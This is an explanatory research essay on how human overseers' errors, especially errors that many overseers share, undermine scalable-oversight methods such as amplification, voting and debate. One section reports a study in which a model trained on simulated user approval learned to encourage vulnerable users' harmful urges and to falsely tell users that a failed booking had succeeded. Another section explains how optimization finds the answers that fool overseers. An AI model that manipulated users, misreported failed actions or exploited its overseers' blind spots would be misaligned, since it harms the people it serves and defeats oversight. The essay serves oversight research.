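People in the confirmation-bias experiments made the opposite error, accepting most of the model's wrong answers. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues tested no people and always displayed the evidence that exposed a mistake. Still, in an amplification experiment with simulated overseers like theirs, too few errors could pass up the tree and too much work could be repeated, so neither figure would be a good guide to how human overseers would perform.

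### What a faithful simulation would need

An average error rate is not enough to describe an overseer. The table below compares four imaginary staffs who all make mistakes on 10% of their judgments and differ only in where those mistakes fall. A vote of three gives very different results across the four staffs.

| Where the mistakes fall | Error rate after a vote of three |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all judgments | 2.8% |
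| On a quarter of the overseers, who err 34% of the time while the rest err 2%, with panels drawn at random | 2.8% |
| In the last two hours of an eight-hour shift, at 34% against 2% earlier, with all three voters on the same schedule | 6.8% |
| On a tenth of the questions, which everyone gets wrong | 10% |

The first two staffs do equally well, but a project could reduce the second's error rate after voting to about 0.1% by finding and removing the careless overseers. It could improve the third by having voters work at different hours, although such a steep decline during a shift is unlikely, given the study of Swedish nurses. Neither change would help the fourth. Random label noise, as in *AlpacaFarm*, simulates only the first staff.

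A faithful simulation has to make the chance of a mistake depend on the question, the person and the time, and it needs data to set the size of each effect. Suppose a project asks five people the same 200 questions with known answers, then asks them again a few days later at a different hour. That makes 2,000 judgments, or about 67 hours of work at two minutes each. An error rate of 10% would give about 200 mistakes, which is enough to show whether a few questions or a few people account for most of them, but not to measure a small effect of tiredness.

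Simulating particular people is harder still. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to build a language-model agent of each participant. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, the agent would match about 68%.

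This is a fairer standard than raw agreement, since no simulation can be expected to predict answers that the person would not repeat. But a high score does not show that the agent is as inconsistent as the person, because an agent that always gave the person's most likely answer could score very well without ever contradicting itself. Survey questions also ask about attitudes people already hold, whereas an overseer has to work out how to split an unfamiliar question.

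Whatever form the simulation takes, the project can correct its results with a sample of human judgments. In the two-stage design Kim proposes, a model rates all N items and people rate a random sample of n. The estimate of the average human rating is then the model's average over all N items plus the average difference between human and model ratings in the sample. If the model is too lenient by half a point on average in the sample, the estimate drops by half a point.

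The number of human ratings needed depends on how well the model predicts them. Let n* be the number of ratings a study would need if it used only people, and let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. Rearranging Kim's formula gives

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

In Kim's example, a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs only 65 when it adds 2,000 ratings from a model that explains 70% of the variation. Adding more model ratings saves little after that, because the study still needs at least n* × (1 − R²) human ratings, which is 200 × 0.3 = 60 here.

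A model saves far fewer human ratings when it predicts individual judgments badly. If people and a model choose each of two options equally often and agree 65% of the time, as in *AlpacaFarm*, R² is only 0.09, so a study that needed 200 human ratings would still need at least 182.

How well a model predicts human ratings also varies with the subject. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the task. People should rate more of the items where the model is unreliable. In one of Kim's examples, the model predicts 500 items well and 500 badly. The best plan uses 94 human ratings, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A plan that puts most of the human ratings in the first group needs 195 for the same precision.

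This method corrects an average and treats the human ratings as correct. It therefore cannot show when people are wrong, or whether the model makes mistakes on different questions than they do. To calibrate a simulated overseer, a project would also have to compare the model's pattern of mistakes with people's, using questions with known answers.

### Why simple stand-ins should come first

Simple stand-ins are still useful. *B-Pref* could attribute the poor results to wrong labels only because it also trained agents with the ideal teacher. If a method fails with an overseer who never errs, more realistic overseers are unlikely to fix it, and a scripted test can expose the problem in days at almost no cost.

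Making simulated overseers more realistic also carries risks, because someone has to choose a number for each added weakness, such as how often labels flip or how quickly attention fades. *AlpacaFarm* tuned one such number until the simulation showed the effect it was looking for. With ten numbers to adjust, a researcher could probably produce almost any result. Measuring them all properly would require a large human study, and a project with that much human data might do better to run the experiment with human overseers.

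The argument supports starting with simple stand-ins and then adding human weaknesses to them. The single GPT-4 prompt in *AlpacaFarm* was cheap, consistent and in good agreement with people, but using it did not show the point at which training began to do harm. Adding noise was easy and apparently enough to make that point visible.

The 2018 script would be just as easy to modify. In permutation powering, a researcher could have the script misread 5% of its look-ups at random in one run, and always misread the same three of the 64 elements (also about 5%) in another. H′ might average out the random mistakes, but it would learn the fixed ones as if they were correct, and so would X. Comparing the two runs would show how much the pattern of errors affects amplification itself, without any human labels.

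## Can the errors that overseers share be repaired?

A shared error is a mistake that many overseers make on the same question or under the same conditions. The 96% success rate calculated earlier for the 127-node tree, with three voters at each node, holds only if there are no shared errors. Even a small proportion of them lowers it sharply.

### When half of a 1% error rate is shared

Each overseer still errs on 1% of questions, but all three voters at a node now make half of those errors together, perhaps because a subquestion is misleadingly worded.

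1. At 0.5% of nodes, all three voters are wrong and the vote fails.
2. At the other nodes, each voter errs independently about 0.5% of the time. Two or more of them err with probability 3 × 0.005² − 2 × 0.005³, which is about 0.0075%.
3. The chance that a node fails is therefore about 0.5% + 0.0075% = 0.5075%, and the tree succeeds with probability (1 − 0.005075)¹²⁷, or about 52%.

Almost all of the remaining failures come from the first step, which extra voters do not affect. The table gives the tree's success rate for different proportions of shared errors, with every overseer still wrong 1% of the time.

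| Share of errors that strike all voters | Vote of three | Vote of five | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| All | 28% | 28% | 28% |

With unlimited voters, only shared errors count toward the earlier limit of about one error in 1,200 questions for a 90% success rate. At a total error rate of 1%, no more than about 8% of the errors could be shared. Shared errors lower the success rate more in larger trees. In the 781-node tree, the success rate of a vote of three falls from 79% to 2% when half of the errors are shared.

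### What a thousand raters are worth

Survey statisticians have a standard way to describe how much information a group loses when its members resemble one another. If people come in clusters of n, such as offices or contractors, the Kish design effect is

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two judgments from the same cluster are than two from different clusters. A group of N people is worth N/D independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this to 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with one judgment each. If ρ is 0.1, D is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones.

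Hiring more people into the same five clusters would barely help, because a cluster is never worth more than 1/ρ independent raters, or 10 in this case. Spreading the same 1,000 people over 100 clusters of 10 would make them worth about 526 independent raters.

For a small panel the loss seems minor, since three voters with a ρ of 0.1 are worth 2.5 independent ones. But voting works because two people rarely make a mistake together, and correlation changes that a great deal. If ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors, both of them err with probability

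ε² + ρε(1 − ε)

At ε = 1%, two voters both err 0.01% of the time if they are independent and about 0.11% of the time if ρ is 0.1, which is about 11 times as often. The 10% and 50% rows of the table correspond closely to correlations of 0.1 and 0.5.

These values of ρ are only illustrations. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured it for people who rate AI answers.

Correlation between raters increases uncertainty but doesn't change the size of a constant bias. In the rater-state hypothesis described earlier, strain moves an even split between two answers to 53% against 47%, whether raters are independent or correlated. With 1,000 independent raters, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a project might just notice this shift if it knew how unaffected raters would answer. With correlated raters equivalent to 48 independent ones, the margin is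 about 14 points, and the shift is too small to detect.

A project can make voters' errors less correlated by recruiting voters from different offices, with different training and working hours. But only an outside standard can reveal a bias that all of those offices share.

### Questions on which every copy fails

Some shared errors come from the question itself, so varying the working conditions does not prevent them. In 2016 Christiano distinguished these from the rare failures that his voting procedure was meant to reduce. He later illustrated the difference with copies of himself. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. Ten copies are very unlikely to feel it together, so the others can outvote the one who does. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group's work, it would persuade all ten copies who saw it.

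Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for making it harder to find an input, such as an argument, on which the system fails. He preferred measuring this difficulty to counting bad inputs, because even a very rare one is dangerous if an adversary or a training process can find it.

Voting makes errors more likely on questions that each overseer is more likely to get wrong than right. If each overseer gets a question wrong 80% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent. A unanimous panel of three is then 64 times as likely to be wrong as right, so agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

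Voting can make success less likely even when the average error rate is low. If overseers are wrong 80% of the time on 1.25% of questions, and never wrong on the rest, their average error rate is 1%. In the 127-node tree, a single overseer at each node gives a 28% chance of success. A vote of three lowers it to 24% and a vote of five to 22%, with three and five times as much work for overseers.

Christiano proposed repairing such errors by stopping any overseer from seeing a whole dangerous input. In a procedure he called meta-execution, each overseer handles a small piece and passes on an abstract description of it. If a phrase always made people behave badly, one overseer might see its first word and another its second, and nobody would read the whole phrase. The hope is that the simplest input that can mislead a person is more complicated than the pieces people need to see.

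Christiano sketched a way to make "complicated" precise, using an imagined person who generates questions at random. Half of the time, this person thinks of a large question and takes one of its subquestions. The less likely a question is to come up, the more complex it is. "When did this happen?" is simple by this measure because it could be part of many larger questions. If every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is certain to be simpler than the question above it when at least 32 equally likely questions could have led to it. Christiano doubted that this was the right definition, but it shows that a proof would need a rule that keeps making questions simpler until they are safe.

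He also thought a project could test whether simple questions are safe. He estimated that ten people could try about two million questions a year at 30 seconds each, and that with a little selection they would find dangerous ones ten to a thousand times as often as by random sampling. He felt fairly comfortable assuming that none of 100 million random questions could corrupt a careful overseer.

Splitting a task into small pieces can remove one kind of shared error and introduce another. Seeing only a small piece can mislead people, as the mistaken marriage proposal in the book-summarising experiment showed. A group in which nobody reads a whole sentence will also translate French badly, and Christiano accepted that splitting would lose some abilities. People still have to judge an argument at some point, and they may share a faulty intuition about a step too small to split. Christiano later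 added a note that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

### What training does to overseers' errors

When the right decision is the most common one in its records for a kind of question, H′ averages out random error and can learn from very poor data. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues showed that networks could learn to recognise handwritten digits even when random labels far outnumbered correct ones. With 20 random labels for every correct one, the right digit gets about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit about 10%, and that small difference is enough to learn from, given sufficient data.

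If most overseers overlook the same flaw in a ridership forecast, approval will be the most common decision in the records, and a perfectly trained H′ will approve the forecast every time. Training on more records will make H′ more confident in the wrong decision.

Some evidence of this comes from models that learn from other models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. In one case, 40% of the labels were wrong, and one commentator roughly estimated from the published graphs that the strong model was wrong about 34% of the time. By that estimate, the strong model corrected some of the weak model's errors but repeated most of them, and these repeated errors made up about 28 of the 34 percentage points.

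Overseers' errors have a different effect when X learns by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Christiano pointed out that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a good answer deserves 0.9, its expected reward is at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, even if the overseer gives it 0 whenever they fail. A harmful answer that deserves 0.1 has an expected reward of at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.109. The good answer's expected reward is much higher, so X should still avoid seriously bad actions.

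The argument works if the overseer has the same 1% chance of failing on every answer, but not if the overseer always fails on a particular 1%. The average error is the same in both cases, but in the second the reward for those answers can be wrong by nearly the whole scale, and training searches for high rewards. If 1% of X's possible answers would fool the overseer into giving full marks, a batch of 16 random answers has a 15% chance of containing one. For a batch of 100 the chance is 63%, and for 1,000 it is over 99.99%. With large batches, a method that keeps the highest-scoring answer will therefore usually keep one that fools the overseer. Christiano made a similar point himself, writing that strong optimization for human approval would probably find the cases where human judgment is unreasonable.

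Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else.

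A 2% failure rate spread evenly over all conversations would have moved the reward by at most 0.02, but the model could tell from a user's background which conversations involved vulnerable users. The researchers had made this easy by having a language model write traits for these users that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users may be harder to identify, and the experiment used no human feedback, so it shows how training can exploit such a weakness, but not how often the weakness occurs.

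In another of their settings, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that none of the users could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Adding users would not have helped, because they could not have seen the error either. Showing them the tool's output probably would have helped, which makes this shared error easier to repair than a shared gap in understanding.

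Williams and colleagues also tried two repairs during training. Mixing in standard safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly.

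Optimization can also magnify a small bias that affects every comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift from 50% to 53% in how often overseers prefer one answer to another adds about 0.12 to the difference between the answers' learned rewards. If training includes a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model, the extra 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ). With a λ of 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3-fold, so a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the favoured one 77% of the time afterwards.

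### Letting a debater overwrite some answers

A different approach is to accept that some shared errors will remain and trust only conclusions that would survive them. Irving (2025) proposes this for debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and co-developed the random-oracle analysis described earlier. His setting is close to amplification, since the full computation is typically a tree with human judgments at its leaves.

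He assumes that humans are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice, an AI system, argues that a claim is true, and Bob, another AI system, tries to refute her. Bob has an extra power:

1. He chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones on which he rejects the human answer.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a human, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

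If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Suppose her argument rests on 100 human judgments and Bob can overwrite five of them. She loses if she needs all 100, but if she needs only a majority and 90 favor her, she still has 85 after Bob's changes. Bob doesn't need to know which judgments are actually wrong, because an argument that survives the worst five changes survives any five. The rule would handle errors that all humans share, which voting cannot.

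The fraction has no meaning until someone specifies the distribution of questions. Irving considers using either a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to humans.

A low error rate on a natural distribution of questions gives little protection. If the distribution contains a million questions and ε is 1%, people may be wrong on 10,000 of them, and a debate that asks 50 questions could draw all 50 from those 10,000. With the debaters' own distribution, developers can at least see the questions. But the assumption becomes much stronger, because people must rarely err even on the questions that skilled debaters have learned to ask.

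Bob's rule is also hard to specify, because a list of every question he rejects would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff answers whether Bob rejects a given question, and is reset after each answer so that earlier questions cannot influence the next one. Putting a random sample of questions to Cliff shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff must work out his whole strategy before the debate begins. Irving would prefer to build the strategy up as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can contain overlapping questions, and he did not know how to keep the total within the limit.

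### Can anyone check ε?

Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could verify ε when many important questions have no known answers to compare with. He also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's changes. In his analogy, the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops running, and an infallible source of answers to such questions replaces the human. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so Bob could change the answers to all of them and stay within his limit.

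This second objection applies when Bob chooses his rule after hearing the debate question, as he does in Irving's version with Cliff. It is another form of the distribution problem. The broader the set of questions, the easier it is for Bob to fit everything relevant to one debate into a small fraction of that set.

Irving replied to the first objection with two options. One is to put more resources into answering a sample of questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and compare the results with the ordinary answers. Finding no differences on 300 questions from the right distribution could give about 95% confidence that the rate of such differences was below 1%. At ten hours of expert work per question, that would take 3,000 hours. The test would miss any mistake that the experts also made, and Irving acknowledged that knowing the right distribution is hard.

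The other option is to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving said this was not "amazing", but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. It gives the largest margin for error that still leaves the system useful, but no evidence that human errors fall within that margin.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed theory of error, because mistakes depend on whether a person is tired, rushed, skilled or being manipulated. Such a theory could narrow down where Bob needs to make his changes, but using a single ε requires much less knowledge about people.

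### Proofs for conclusions that survive some errors

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use the same idea without debaters in *How to Avoid Debate*. They study a single AI system that must convince a verifier that a long computation with many human judgments produced the claimed output. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the judgments never changes its output.

If a computation is robust to errors in 1% of its judgments, spot checks are enough to verify those judgments. If more than 1% of the judgments that the system reports are false, 300 random checks will expose at least one false judgment about 95% of the time. If fewer than 1% are false, they cannot change the result. The verifier also needs proof that the output follows from the reported judgments. When later questions depend on earlier answers, as they can in amplification, the system must first commit to its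 record with a kind of numerical fingerprint, so that it cannot alter the record during the check.

Spot checks compare the record with what people say, so they don't reveal errors that people share. A robust computation can still tolerate those errors, but they count toward the same limit as the AI system's false reports. If the limit is 1% of the questions and people are wrong on 0.8%, only 0.2% remains for false reports.

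Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that many tasks could become more robust through redundancy, either by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking several people helps only with random errors. Rephrasing could also expose some shared errors, such as the 15-point gap between the two versions of the nuclear reactor prompt in PluriHarms, but it would not expose a belief that people hold however the question is worded.

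Tests of this kind of robustness are at an early stage. A proof of concept in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) used majority votes over partial views of 50 handwritten digits. The researchers selected images that met their robustness requirement, and they note that a verifier could have estimated these majorities on its own by sampling some of the views. Such a test can't show how robust a decision about transit policy would be.

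Theory alone may not take the approach much further. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol that is simpler than an earlier one and has stronger guarantees, but covers the same class of sufficiently stable problems. The paper also proves that the protocol is the best possible for each problem unless researchers assume more about the structure of human judgments. They would need evidence about people to justify such assumptions.

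### Combining evidence that is not independent

An overseer can also go wrong by combining sound subanswers badly. For example, five analyses might each, taken alone, triple the odds that transit design A is the better choice. If the analyses are independent, together they raise even odds to 243 to 1, or 99.6%. If all five rest on the same ridership forecast, they may amount to one piece of evidence, with odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Even if the strength of each analysis is stated correctly, a panel of overseers could all treat the five as independent and agree on far too high a figure.

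In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing oversight methods, including amplification, have no satisfactory way to handle this. They worry about a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Ten papers might each suggest that the new system is not pursuing a hidden goal, but all depend on the same untested theory of how such systems behave. Treating the papers as independent would make the system look much safer than the evidence justifies.

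The problem is probably worse in a tree than in an ordinary research group, because the subanswers all come from copies of the same X, which share training data and habits. Looking for similar pairs of results is not enough either, because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group of findings can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly, for example when a new system gains an ability that several earlier papers had assumed it lacked.

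One partial repair is to map which conclusions depend on which assumptions, as engineers sometimes do in safety assessments. In a tree, each subanswer could list its main assumptions, and the overseer above could count pieces of evidence that share an assumption as one. This helps with the connections people recognise. Another is to base the decision on a few especially informative studies, so that there are fewer connections to understand, but the choice of studies may itself contain a shared error. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on tasks that only experts can judge, so that researchers have reliable answers for comparison.

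### Research questions about human judges

The list of open problems in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* includes several possible ways to improve human supervision. It assumes that somebody could in principle determine the quality of each output, so it does not cover disputes purely about values.

Training could give more weight to confident judgments, which would help with a shared error if the people making it were unsure. Suppose two voters choose the wrong answer with 60% confidence each and a third chooses the right one with 90%. A standard weighting by log-odds then favours the right answer, but if the two are each 80% confident, it favours the wrong one. The confirmation-bias experiments described earlier suggest that people who share an error may be confident in it.

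UK AISI also asks whether pooling judgments, discussing them first or taking more time to reflect would improve results. Discussion can repair a shared error if one person has noticed something the others missed and can explain it. It can also turn independent mistakes into a shared one if the first speaker is persuasive and wrong. Recording each person's answer before the discussion would let researchers distinguish the two effects. People who take more time produce fewer judgments, so part of the question is which items to spend the extra time on.

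Another proposal is to make small changes to the inputs of an oversight method run by people and measure how much the results change. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on this. In a tree, researchers could replace one correct subanswer with a plausible wrong one and record how often the final answer changes. They could then reword a question for every voter at a node, to imitate a shared error, and compare the effect with that of changing one voter's answer.
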